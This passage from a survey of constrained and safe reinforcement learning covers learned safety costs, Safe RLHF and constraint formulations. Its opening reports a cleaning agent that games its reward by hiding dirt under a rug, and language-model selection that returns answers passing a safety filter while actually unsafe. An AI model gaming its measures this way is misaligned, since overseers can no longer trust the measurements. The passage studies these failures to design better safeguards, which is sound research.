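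*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a cleaning robot on a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty squares and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts squares that don't look dirty. An agent trained on this reward covered two squares and delivered nothing to the bin.

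Osei then added a cost of 1 for covering dirt and a cost of 1 for ending the episode with undelivered dirt, both with a penalty weight of 2. Covering a square now gained 1 point and lost 2 to the penalty. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. Osei also proves that in this grid, the rise in the sensor reading equals the number of deliveries plus the total cost, so the total cost is exactly the amount by which the sensor overstates deliveries.

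That proof works because the two costs cover every way to improve the reading without cleaning. If Osei had thought only of the rug, an agent could have improved the reading without a penalty by carrying a piece of dirt until the episode ended. The new agent still did this once in its final test, even with the penalty. Osei also gave it demonstrations of proper cleaning and 300 more training episodes than the first agent, so the cost may not fully explain its better behavior. In a real building, nobody could be as confident of having listed every way to improve the reading without cleaning.

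More optimisation can make a small gap worse. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study language-model systems that generate $N$ answers, discard those that a learned safety filter rejects, and return the one with the highest predicted quality. They use *safety hacking* to mean that the returned answer passes the filter but is actually unsafe. Suppose 1% of generated answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer. The chance of returning an unsafe answer is then

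$$1 - 0.99^N,$$

which is 63% for 100 answers and over 99% for 500. The filter makes the same rare error throughout, but a larger search is more likely to find it. Their theory also covers choosing among $N$ independently sampled runs of a robot. It doesn't cover training a policy against a hand-written cost, where the same thing seems plausible but would need its own evidence.

These studies show that a safety measure can improve while the behaviour it is meant to measure gets worse, so it makes sense to test a trained policy on outcomes the cost leaves out. None of them shows a policy that met the limit on a hand-written cost but still caused the harm the cost was meant to prevent.

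### Domain knowledge makes a cost easier to check

Relying on domain knowledge also has a benefit, because the assumptions in a hand-written cost are explicit and other people can check them. If the cost contains $v^2/(2a)$ with $a = 2$, a technician can drive the robot at 1 m/s, apply the brakes and measure whether it stops within 0.25 m.

*System III* (Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate, 2023) expresses safety rules as logical formulas so that people can understand them. A learned model predicts the next state, and the agent gets extra reward if that state satisfies the rule. One example rule requires an agent to keep a minimum distance from an object or move slowly. For the wheeled robot, that might be "stay at least 1 m away, or drive at no more than 1 m/s".

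Anyone who knows the robot's stopping distance can see the flaw in this rule. A robot moving at 1 m/s, 0.1 m from the hazard, obeys the rule but needs 0.25 m to stop. Readers can also catch simple errors. At one point the paper prints a rule for a small grid world with the inequality reversed, which would make the robot stay close to every unsafe square. Nobody could spot an equivalent mistake by reading the 41 parameters of AutoCost's network. The plot by He and colleagues of the searched cost around one hazard helps, but it doesn't show what the network does near several hazards at once.

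People can also review costs that they didn't write. Wang and colleagues use a language model to write cost functions as program code, and a person rejects any that clearly contradict the safety requirements. That review is possible because the code refers to things like distance and speed. (The next section covers costs that come from language models, demonstrations and human labels.)

A reviewer can test the thresholds in a formula but may not notice a hazard it leaves out. Barez and colleagues describe expert constraints as hard to produce and dependent on the domain, so even a readable rule written for one robot may be wrong for another.

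## Learning the cost from demonstrations, labels and language

Many people can drive safely but couldn't write a formula for safe driving. They may still be able to demonstrate it, judge someone else's driving or describe the dangers in words. Researchers have tried to turn all three kinds of information into cost functions.

### Inferring a rule from what an expert avoids

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal and a lion sits on the shorter one. The simulator leaves out the lion, so an agent trained there takes the shorter bridge, but an expert who knows about the lion takes the longer one. The detour gives an observer who doesn't know about the lion evidence that something is wrong with the shorter bridge.

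*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* automates this inference. It needs the reward function, a simulator and a set of *demonstrations*, which are recorded episodes of an expert doing the task safely. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Train an agent to earn as much reward as possible, with no constraints.
2. Find the states and actions that the agent uses and the expert avoids.
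3. Add a cost to them.
4. Retrain the agent with a limit on this cost, and return to step 2 until the agent behaves like the expert.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows the loop on a grid. The first agent heads straight for the goal, and the algorithm forbids the part of its path that the expert never visited. The next agent takes a different path around that area, and the algorithm forbids part of that path too. This continues until the agent's path matches the expert's.

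Anwar and colleagues use a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$ that outputs a number near 1 for permitted actions and near 0 for forbidden ones, so the cost is $1-\zeta(s,a)$. Each update moves the network's parameters in the direction

$$\text{average over expert episodes of } \nabla\log\zeta \;-\; \text{average over agent episodes of } \nabla\log\zeta.$$

The first term makes the network rate the expert's actions as more permitted, and the second makes it rate the agent's actions as less permitted. The terms cancel where the expert and the agent behave alike. The agent then retrains with a Lagrange multiplier and a cost limit slightly above zero. A limit of zero would be impossible to meet because the network never outputs exactly 1.

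### Why the method tends to forbid too much

The same demonstrations can fit many rules. If the wheeled robot's expert always drives around a patch of floor on the left side of the room, the rule could be "avoid that patch", "avoid the left half of the room" or "never turn left".

The usual way of choosing between rules makes this worse. Anwar and colleagues assume that an expert takes a permitted route $\tau$ with probability

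$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'\ \text{permitted}} e^{r(\tau')}},$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the route's total reward. (The full formula has a setting for how consistently the expert picks the best route, which is 1 here.) The algorithm looks for the rule that makes the demonstrations most probable.

Suppose the robot has three routes. A shortcut through a hazard zone earns 3, a normal route earns 2, and a harmless detour earns 1. The expert demonstrates the normal route once.

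| Forbidden routes | Probability of the demonstration |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| The shortcut | 73% |
| The shortcut and the detour | 100% |

The correct rule forbids only the shortcut, but also forbidding the harmless detour gives a better score, because banning anything the expert didn't do always raises the probability of what the expert did.

Anwar and colleagues counter this with a term that rewards the network for forbidding as little as possible. In a simplified version, the algorithm could subtract a fixed penalty for each forbidden route from the log probability. Any penalty between 0.31 and 1.09 gives the correct rule here. With a smaller penalty, the rule also forbids the detour, and with a larger one, it permits everything. The designer therefore has to choose another weight, which is hard to get right without knowing the true rule.

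These methods also need a correct reward. Liu and colleagues explain that many combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same behaviour, so most methods assume the reward is known and infer only the constraint. If an expert avoids a corridor because its floor is noisy, and the reward doesn't include a penalty for noise, the method will treat the corridor as dangerous.

### Demonstrations from several tasks

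A rule that forbids everything the expert didn't do may work for the original task, since the agent can copy the expert. It fails when the goal moves to a place the expert never had a reason to visit.

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), Kim, Swamy and colleagues infer a safety rule from experts who do different tasks while following it. A cook making toast and a cook washing dishes go to different parts of the kitchen, but neither breaks plates. If one expert never enters a corridor and another drives through it, the corridor must be safe.

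Their algorithm is a game between two learners. One trains a policy for each task under the current cost function. The other looks for the cost function that gives those policies the highest cost relative to the experts. It can choose only from cost functions under which every expert is safe, so each new task narrows the choice.

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that the game eventually produces a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is about as safe under the true rule. The proof assumes that the true rule is among the candidates, but the algorithm doesn't have to find it, so the guarantee may not hold for other tasks.

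Recovering the true rule exactly takes much more data. The proof for this case requires a distinct expert policy for every combination of state and action, so a room of 100 squares with four actions would need 400 experts. The experts must be optimal, and the rule must constrain each of them. A more practical result is that, with enough tasks drawn at random, the learned cost will work well on average for new tasks drawn the same way, though it can still work badly on an individual task.

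Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged ant in a maze with permeable walls, where each step inside a wall had a cost of 1. Each of the ten tasks had its own goal in the right-hand column. They plotted the learned walls on a grid of 100 squares, of which 36 were actual walls and 64 were open.

| Source of the constraint | Open squares wrongly marked as wall |
|---|---|
| One task | 15 |
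| Ten constraints learned separately, then averaged | 16 |
| Ten constraints learned separately, taking the strictest at each square | 33 |
| One constraint learned from all ten tasks | 0 |

The false walls learned from one task's data would have prevented the ant from completing more than half of the tasks. Averaging the ten constraints didn't help, probably because most of them wrongly forbade any corridor that only one or two tasks used. Learning from all ten tasks together worked because a single demonstration through a corridor could rule out a wall there.

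The result is impressive, but the set-up was favourable. The demonstrations came from agents trained with the true cost, and the tasks covered every goal in the column. In separate single-task tests, the method also recovered a speed limit and a boundary line for the ant, but only after the researchers restricted the cost to a linear function of speed or position, which required knowing which variable mattered. When they added random noise to the experts' actions, the method no longer found the exact rule, although its policies were as safe as the noisy experts and earned more reward.

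### Separating the task from the constraint

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, don't assume a known reward. They first learn one overall reward that explains the demonstrations and then split it in two:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{constraint}}.$$

The designer lists the variables that the task part of the reward may use, such as the distance to the goal. The algorithm makes that part explain as much of the expert's behaviour as possible. Whatever remains of the reward is the constraint, and its negative is the cost. For a new task, the designer writes a new task reward, keeps the old cost, and sets the limit to the highest cost of any step in the demonstrations.

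One test required a simulated robot to carry an object on a tray without tilting it by more than 15°. The algorithm learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. Jang and colleagues then tested it with the bar and two new objects in 6,000 settings, half of which had new start and goal positions. The method succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials, and they report that it beat the next best method by up to 72% on the new objects. Several rival methods did about as well with the bar and familiar positions but much worse with new objects.

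They also tested a robot that had to stay 0.10 to 0.15 units from a wall and another that had to press on a surface with enough force. On new curved walls and surfaces, their method had the lowest violation rate of the six methods they compared. A real robot arm learned from 16 demonstrations to carry a bar and then carried a T-shaped object without tilting it far.

The separation depends on the designer's list of task variables. In the tray example, the list contains the positions of the tray and the goal. If it also included the object's angle, the penalty for tilting could end up in the task part, leaving little for the constraint. The designer has to know that tilting isn't part of the task, but not which angle is safe. One careless demonstration can also loosen the limit for every later task.

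### Demonstrations by people

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) criticizes earlier methods for judging an episode by multiplying the probabilities that its individual steps are permitted. If each of 1,000 steps has a probability of 0.99, the product is about 0.00004, so an episode can look forbidden even though every step is very likely permitted.

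Their method, SafeQIL, doesn't produce a reusable cost function. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state belongs with the demonstrated ones, and it builds this estimate into the reward:

$$R = \phi(s)\,r(s,a) + \big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s).$$

In a familiar state, $\phi$ is near 1 and the agent gets nearly the full task reward. At $\phi = 0.1$ it gets a tenth of the reward and a penalty of about 2.1. The agent can recover by returning to familiar states. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state above the action that the expert took in the most similar demonstrated state. (The printed formula selects the state with the *lowest* similarity, which is probably a slip.)

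Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The table gives average reward followed by average cost. VICRL is a version of inverse constrained reinforcement learning that estimates a range of possible constraints, while the imitation method is trained only to resemble the demonstrations.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | Imitation | No constraint | People |
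|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 5.3, 34 | 21.9, 63 | 7.2, 45 | 27.5, 49 | 11.4, 0 |
| Point, Circle | 27.1, 29 | 26.3, 5 | 11.9, 34 | 58.8, 392 | 24.3, 0 |
| Car, Button | −3.8, 70 | −14.1, 35 | 0.1, 98 | 19.5, 299 | 14.1, 0 |
| Car, Push | −0.6, 57 | −9.1, 56 | 0.8, 88 | 1.5, 245 | 7.5, 0 |

SafeQIL's cost was 30% to 92% lower than the unconstrained agent's across the four tasks, but its average cost was still above the customary limit of 25 on all of them. The people it learned from had no violations. SafeQIL earned negative reward on the two Car tasks, so it didn't learn to do them. VICRL was much safer on Circle, where the only constraint is a boundary, but on Goal it had more violations than the unconstrained agent.

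These results are less encouraging than those from machine-made demonstrations. People may be less consistent than trained agents, and 40 episodes may be too few for a room whose layout changes every time. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and it used only three training runs per method. Removing SafeQIL's cap on unfamiliar actions lowered the average cost on Goal slightly, from 34 to 29, but results varied much more between runs.

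### Dividing a verdict among the steps

Demonstrations require an expert who can do the task, which is difficult with a six-legged robot, for example. A person may find it easier to watch the robot and judge whether it acted safely. But a cost function must assign a number to every step, and labeling a 1,000-step episode "unsafe" doesn't identify which steps caused the problem.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, propose a simple solution called RLSF. An evaluator watches an episode, which the program has divided into segments, and marks a segment as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The program then gives every step the label of its segment. Many of these labels are wrong, because most steps in an unsafe segment are harmless. However, a harmless state will usually turn up in safe segments too, and a truly unsafe one never will.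 With enough data, the estimated probability that a state is safe becomes

$$p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{\text{appearances in safe segments}}{\text{appearances in all segments}},$$

and the cost is 1 wherever this is below one half.

Suppose the evaluator labels 100 whole episodes, 50 safe and 50 unsafe. The robot enters the hazard zone only in unsafe episodes, so the zone gets $p_{\text{safe}} = 0$. It passes through a nearby doorway in 20 safe episodes and all 50 unsafe ones, so the doorway gets $p_{\text{safe}} = 20/70 \approx 0.29$ and is assigned a cost of 1, even though it is harmless.

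The problem is worse if most episodes are unsafe. With 60 unsafe episodes out of 100, even the starting position gets 0.4 and counts as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues had a similar problem in their driving tasks, where an untrained car was so dangerous that an evaluator would have marked every long segment as unsafe.

If the labels are correct and cover every state, these errors can only make the learned cost higher than the true cost, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. The agent may be too cautious as a result. On the Car robot's Circle task, RLSF earned a reward of 9.4, compared with 14.3 for the best agent trained on the true cost, and raising the limit improved its performance. But nobody knows in advance how far to raise the limit, and raising it too far could let the true cost exceed the original limit.

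Shorter segments reduce the errors, which disappear only when each segment is a single step. Chirra and colleagues used single steps in the driving tasks and in the Goal and Push tasks, where the robot touches small obstacles too briefly for longer segments to be informative. RLSF therefore used whole-episode labels only on the simpler tasks. On the harder ones, an evaluator would have to make 1,000 judgements to label one 1,000-step episode. To reduce this work, RLSF sends the evaluator an episode only if it contains enough unfamiliar states. In one comparison, it used about 1,950 queries.

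On seven of eleven benchmark tasks, RLSF performed at least roughly 80% as well as the best agent trained on the true cost. On the Point robot's Goal task, it earned a reward of 24.7 at an average cost of 35, under a limit of 40, while the agent trained on the true cost earned 26.2 at a cost of 34. On both Push tasks, RLSF earned about half as much reward as the agent trained on the true cost. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLSF because it sets RLSF's average over six runs against the best agent trained on the true cost.

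Chirra and colleagues also reused a cost learned with the Point robot to train the four-legged Doggo robot without collecting new labels. With the reused cost, Doggo earned 1.20 on the Goal task, compared with 1.45 with the true cost, and was slightly safer. For this to work, they had removed speed, acceleration and other facts about the robot's body from the cost's inputs. A cost that needs those inputs, such as one based on stopping distance, couldn't move between robots this way.

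### When the limit is unknown too

RLSF assumes that the designer knows the cost limit. TraCeS, the method in *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025), requires neither the limit nor the number of constraints. It learns only from labels that mark a whole or partial episode as "safe" if its total cost stayed within the unknown limit.

The labels don't determine the cost or the budget when both are learned together, because adding 10 to the budget and to every episode's total cost leaves every label unchanged. TraCeS instead estimates, after each step, the probability that the episode is still safe. It scores the step by the ratio of the new probability to the old one.

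Suppose the estimates after each of five steps are 1, 1, 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45. The scores are then 1, 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 1, which multiply to 0.45. The fourth step gets most of the blame because it halved the probability that the episode is safe. The fifth gets none because it left the probability unchanged, even though the episode is already more likely to be unsafe than safe. The same action can also get different scores depending on how much of the budget the robot has used. TraCeS assumes that later steps can't make an unsafe episode safe again, which is true if costs are never negative.

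The designer no longer chooses a cost limit but still chooses the share of episodes that must be safe, which Low and Kumar set at 90%. They turn the scores into a sum by taking logarithms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \log(\text{score}_t)\right] \ge \log 0.9.$$

Without discounting, this is stricter than the original requirement. If 95% of episodes are certainly safe and the other 5% have a 1% chance of being safe, the average chance of being safe is just over 95%. But the average logarithm is −0.23, below the required −0.105, so the policy fails the stricter requirement.

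With discounting, the formula can be much too lenient. Suppose that in every episode the probability of safety drops from 1 to 0.01 at step 500. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the sum is only about −0.03, so the policy passes even though 99% of its episodes are unsafe. Low and Kumar report performance close to that of an agent given the true constraints, so this may not have been a problem in their tests, but it is worth checking when episodes are long.

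Gelo and colleagues' redistribution method, described earlier, starts from more precise labels, because each unsafe recording ends at its first violation.

| Method | What the evaluator supplies | What the designer must know | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLSF | A verdict on each segment, or on each step in harder tasks | The cost limit | About 80% or more of known-cost performance on 7 of 11 tasks |
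| TraCeS | A verdict on each whole or partial episode | The share of episodes that must be safe | Close to an agent with the true constraints, according to Low and Kumar |
| Redistribution | Recordings that end at the first violation | That there is a single yes/no constraint | Predicted cost rises before a violation, on one simulated road |

Evaluators also judge different things in the two methods. An RLSF evaluator marks a segment as unsafe after one brief contact with a hazard, while a TraCeS evaluator accepts an episode with some contact as long as the total is tolerable. The TraCeS judgment seems harder for a person to make consistently, because it requires deciding how much contact is too much. Neither study can settle this, because both used a script with access to the true cost instead of human evaluators.

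### Costs written or judged in language

A language model can write a cost function from a description of the hazards. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* uses this approach for agents that learn from recordings. The cost function was deliberately cautious and labelled 40% of safe samples as unsafe.

A cost function this cautious needs a higher limit. A safe policy that visited similar states would incur a cost of about 400 in a 1,000-step episode without breaking any real rule. Under the usual limit of 25, training would push the policy away from safe states. Before choosing a limit, the designer would have to measure the function's cost on behaviour known to be safe, which requires some way to recognise safe behaviour.

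People can at least read and reject such functions, as they do in the work by Wang and colleagues. But if nobody tells the language model which sensor readings are distances to hazards, or that the robot takes a metre to stop, its code may look sensible and still be wrong.

Researchers also learn costs for language models themselves. Developers often train these models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare answers and a second model learns to predict which they would prefer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had people judge separately which of two answers was more helpful and which was more harmful. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmfulness judgements, then used a Lagrange multiplier to balance the two while training the language model.

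Comparisons alone can't provide a limit, because adding 10 to every cost leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Dai and colleagues therefore also asked people to label each answer as safe or unsafe, and trained the cost model to give unsafe answers positive numbers and safe answers negative ones, with zero as the boundary. They reported that the language model trained with these costs gave far fewer harmful answers than the one they started with.

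However, the limit applies to the average cost, and the costs of a language model's answers can be negative. Nine very safe answers at −1 and one harmful answer at +8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. The costs usually used for robots can't be negative, so careful behaviour at one step can't cancel harm at another. To prevent such cancelling in a language model, a designer could count only the positive part of each answer's cost.

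### The knowledge that people still supply

None of these methods require the designer to write a formula, and some don't require a threshold either. For example, Jang and colleagues' algorithm was not given 15° as the largest safe tilt. This is useful when experts can recognise danger but can't put a number on it.

When the cost is learned, designers still have to supply much of the knowledge that they would otherwise write into a cost function. Kim and colleagues chose speed or position as the input to the cost, Jang and colleagues listed the task variables, and Chirra and colleagues removed readings about the robot's body. With a language model, designers make the same choices in the prompt. These choices are easier than writing a full cost function, but mistakes in them are harder to notice because they show up only in the behaviour of a trained agent.

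A designer who writes a cost by hand can include a staircase that the robot has never seen, but a method that learns from examples needs recordings of robots near stairs. Without them, a method designed to infer few constraints will probably permit the stairs, while one that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe will avoid the stairs and every harmless place missing from the recordings. Collecting labels also requires letting a robot approach the stairs, so it makes sense to collect the first unsafe examples in a simulator.

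The experiments also rarely test the situation that makes these methods attractive, where nobody has written the cost. Apart from the SafeQIL study, the robot experiments that learned from demonstrations or verdicts mostly used experts trained on a known cost or scripts with access to it. This lets researchers measure how close the learned cost is to the true one. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human verdicts would be noisier and call for tests with real people. Until there are more such tests, it is probably most defensible to use a learned cost alongside a simple hand-written indicator for the harms that everyone can already name.

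## Classifications of constraint handling meant to hold across tasks

A safety cost depends heavily on the robot and its surroundings, whether people write it or learn it from examples. How a designer handles the limit on that cost may depend less on the task, and several researchers have classified constraint handling without mentioning hazards or motors. A classification would be useful to a designer with a new task if it avoided task-specific terms, covered every known method and helped predict which method will work.

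### Changing the objective or the exploration

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divides methods into two groups. The first group changes the *optimisation criterion*, the quantity that training maximises, to the worst-case return, a mix of return and risk, the return subject to constraints, or a measure from finance such as value at risk. The second group keeps the ordinary return and changes *exploration*, the way the agent tries out actions. These methods use demonstrations, a teacher's advice or a measure of risk to keep the agent away from danger.

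None of these terms is specific to a task, but the classification gives little detail about constraints, because the whole CMDP framework is a single branch of one of its two halves. Some later methods also fit it badly. For example, a filter that replaces unsafe actions changes exploration, but it usually stays on after training, when exploration is over. García and Fernández acknowledge that the two halves overlap, since changing the criterion also changes how the agent explores.

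The division helps predict whether a method prevents violations early in training. García and Fernández observe that with most methods that change the criterion, the agent repeatedly enters dangerous situations until it has learned the new objective, whereas a teacher can intervene from the first steps. Among later methods, those that use multipliers learn from violations, while a verified action filter prevents them from the start. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly separates learning with constraints from safe exploration.

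García and Fernández also wanted a measure of risk that would work for any task, which they called an open problem. They use a grid with two goals and some error states to show that the variance of the return isn't such a measure. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, while entering an error state gives no reward and ends the episode. The return of a policy that leads straight to the error states varies no more than that of one that leads to the goals, so a limit on variance wouldn't rule it out.

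They suggest instead measuring how familiar a state is to the agent, for example by its distance from states it has already visited. This requires no description of the hazard, but it doesn't measure harm, so a pond that a robot has driven into many times would count as familiar.

### Sorting by the form of the limit

A 2021 survey by Liu, Halev and Liu separates *cumulative* constraints, which limit a total over time, from *instantaneous* ones, which apply at every step. This division also uses no task-specific terms, but on its own it groups limits on the average total cost with limits on every episode's total. Policies P and Q from earlier both met the limit on the average, but only P met the limit on every episode.

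The 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues treats these as separate formulations and asks how its seven formulations are related. It compares their *feasible sets*, meaning the sets of policies that satisfy a constraint, and defines three relations:

- Formulation A *can be transformed* into formulation B if, for every constraint of form A, some constraint of form B has exactly the same feasible set.
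- B is *identical or more general* than a group of formulations if every one of them can be transformed into B.
- B is a *conservative approximation* of A if, for every constraint of form A, some constraint of form B has a feasible set that lies inside A's. Any policy that meets the B constraint then meets the A constraint too, but B may rule out policies that A allows.

For example, a limit on expected visits to unsafe states can be transformed into a limit on expected total cost with an indicator cost.

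Wachi and colleagues identify two general formulations, both of which limit cost at each step with a threshold that can change over time. They prove that the formulation for *expected* cost is identical to or more general than limits on expected total cost and on expected visits to unsafe states. The *almost-sure* formulation is likewise identical to or more general than almost-sure limits on total cost and on per-step cost with a fixed threshold.

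Both proofs turn a limit on total cost into a limit on the cost of each step by tracking the remaining budget $b_t$, which starts at $d$ and changes after each step as in *Saute RL*. The total stays within $d$ exactly when $c_t\le b_t$ at every step. (The printed lemma ends its sum one step too early, but the proof uses the correct total.) Suppose the budget is 2, costs are not discounted, and an episode has five steps.

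| Step | Cost | Budget before the step | Cost within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | No |

The per-step check fails at step 4, when the total goes from 2 to 3. With $\gamma_c=0.9$, the budgets are 2, 2.22, 1.36, 1.51 and 0.57. The check still fails at step 4, and the discounted total of 2.29 is also over the limit.

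The proofs assume that costs are never negative. If the costs were 3 and then −2, the total of 1 would be within a limit of 2, but the per-step check would fail at the first step. The conversion therefore doesn't hold for the costs in *Safe RLHF*, which are negative for safe answers.

The conversion applies to every possible episode in the almost-sure formulations and to averages in the expected formulations, where the average cost at each step must not exceed the average remaining budget.

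Another theorem uses the earlier bound on the chance of any violation to show that an undiscounted limit on expected visits is a conservative approximation of the joint chance constraint. This relation is weak, because even a constraint that no policy can meet counts as a conservative approximation of almost any other. The approximation's practical value depends on how many safe policies it rules out.

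### Limits of the conversions

The thresholds in these conversions depend on the cost that the policy has already incurred. Suppose a robot decides at each of two steps whether to enter a hazard, and its expected total cost may be at most 1, which allows it to enter at either step but not both. Any two fixed thresholds that allow each entry separately also allow both. Changing the cost function doesn't help, because per-step limits restrict the two decisions separately, while a limit on the total links them.

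The conversion works only if the second threshold drops to 0 for a policy that entered at the first step. In the almost-sure case, the robot can make this adjustment by subtracting its costs as it goes. In the expected case, the threshold is an average over episodes, which the robot can't observe during a single run. The theorem for expected costs therefore holds only in a loose sense, with thresholds that vary from policy to policy.

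No theorem in the survey converts between the expected and almost-sure families. Wachi and colleagues also leave out of their theory constraints such as limits on the variance of the return, a requirement that the agent can always return to a safe starting state, and rules written in formal logic or ordinary language. Conditional value at risk isn't among the seven formulations.

Some constraints don't assign a cost to each step. Liu and colleagues' survey of inverse constrained reinforcement learning describes a neural network that scores a whole trajectory without dividing the score into steps. The remaining-budget conversion then has no per-step cost to subtract.

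Of the 46 entries in the survey's list of algorithms, 22 are for expected total cost and only six are for the two general formulations. Among the 17 entries for expected total cost that learn by interacting with their surroundings, one guarantees safety during training. Seven of the eight entries for almost-sure per-step cost with a fixed threshold do. The formulation is therefore a strong predictor of which guarantees are available, but a much weaker one of which algorithm will earn the most reward on a new task.

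### Generalised safe exploration and MASE

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) defines the more general of the almost-sure formulations, the *generalised safe exploration* problem. At every step, including during training, the cost must not exceed a threshold that the agent learns only when it reaches that step. The threshold can depend on what has happened so far, as a remaining budget does.

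The 2023 paper also claims that a limit on *expected* visits to unsafe states can be transformed into this problem, but the 2024 survey places that limit in the other family. The survey seems right, at least when policies can choose at random. In the earlier fork example, a policy that takes the direct route half the time averages 25 unsafe steps, and one that takes it 60% of the time averages 30. Only the first policy meets a limit of 25 on the average, but both can produce exactly the same episodes, so either both satisfy a rule that must hold in every episode or both break it.

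Solving the problem requires some way to know an action's cost before taking it. The algorithm in the 2023 paper, MASE, uses a model that predicts the cost $\mu(s,a)$ along with an error bound $\Gamma(s,a)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true cost is within $\Gamma$ of the prediction for every state and action. Costs lie between 0 and 1, and $b_t$ is now whatever threshold applies at step $t$. Training works as follows:

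1. Allow only actions with $\min(1,\ \mu+\Gamma)\le b_t$, and let the policy choose among them.
2. Observe the reward, the cost and the next state, and update the threshold.
3. If the next state has no allowed action, trigger an emergency stop that returns the agent to its starting state.
4. After an emergency stop, replace the reward for the action that led there with a penalty of $-k/\Gamma_{\min}$, where $k$ is a constant and $\Gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest error bound among the actions available in the next state.
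5. Train the policy with any ordinary algorithm, improve the cost model and recalculate the stored penalties.

Suppose the threshold is 0.4. Driving forward has a predicted cost of 0.3 with an error bound of 0.2, so its cost could be as high as 0.5, and MASE blocks it. If more data reduces the error bound to 0.05, the highest plausible cost falls to 0.35, and MASE allows the robot to drive forward.

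The penalty grows as the model's uncertainty falls. With $k=1$, the penalty for an emergency stop is 5 when the smallest error bound is 0.2 and 100 when it is 0.01. Early in training, the model often triggers unnecessary stops, so a large penalty would teach the agent to avoid safe places.

Wachi and colleagues prove that MASE stays safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the cost model is accurate enough and $k$ is large enough, the best policy under the modified reward is also the best policy for the original problem. This assumes that the best policy always stays some distance below the threshold and that the emergency stop works everywhere. A stop in a simulator just resets the episode, but on a real site someone may have to fetch the robot.

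MASE was tested on Safety Gym's easier constrained Goal task with the Point and Car robots, using five random seeds and a limit of 20 unsafe steps in every episode. MASE met the limit in every episode. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which aim to limit the average number of unsafe steps per episode, often exceeded the limit even after training had converged. *Saute RL* was much safer than those two but exceeded the limit in some episodes. MASE also learned faster than *Saute RL*, but after convergence its reward was lower than that of the other methods.

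The emergency stop may explain much of MASE's safety. Each step has a cost of at most 1, so with undiscounted costs the check blocks nothing while at least one unsafe step remains in the budget. Once the robot has used all 20 unsafe steps, an action is allowed only if $\mu+\Gamma$ is zero or less, which will rarely happen while the model has any uncertainty. MASE would therefore mostly work by ending the episode when the budget runs out. None of the other methods had an emergency stop, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the general formulation helped.

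### Constraints on a vector of measurements

Miryoosefi and colleagues generalise in a different direction. At each step, the agent receives a list of measurements, such as distance travelled, contact with a rock and which square it is on. Their discounted totals, averaged over episodes, form a vector $\bar{\mathbf z}(\pi)$, and the constraint is

$$\bar{\mathbf z}(\pi)\in\mathcal C,$$

where $\mathcal C$ is a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. An ordinary CMDP gives each cost its own limit, which makes $\mathcal C$ a box-like region. A convex set can also have a curved boundary, for example to require that the agent spread its time fairly evenly over the room.

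The ApproPO algorithm turns the problem into a game between a set of weights and a policy. In each round, a standard algorithm trains a policy on the weighted sum of the measurements, and the weights then shift towards the measurements that are furthest out of bounds. The final policy runs one of the trained policies, chosen at random, in each episode. Apart from errors in training and measurement, its distance from $\mathcal C$ exceeds the smallest possible distance by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Halving that bound takes four times as many rounds, and each round requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

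Choosing among policies at random also requires the set to be convex. Suppose a robot must average either at most 5 wall contacts or at most 5 hazard steps. One policy averages 20 contacts and no hazard steps, and another averages no contacts and 20 hazard steps. Each policy meets the rule, but choosing between them with equal probability gives an average of 10 contacts and 10 hazard steps, which violates it.

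This classification can cover more than averages if the designer expands the state. Suppose the state includes the remaining budget, and one of the measurements is 1 at the step where the budget runs out and 0 otherwise. Requiring the expected value of this measurement to be exactly zero is the same as requiring episodes to stay within budget with probability 1. However, ApproPO only approaches the set and may never reach that zero.

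The designer still has to choose what to measure, and changing a measurement's units changes how much its violations count in the distance to the set. In small grid-world experiments, Miryoosefi and colleagues found ApproPO competitive with RCPO on ordinary limits. ApproPO also handled a diversity requirement that RCPO could not.

### Constraints as learned changes to the reward

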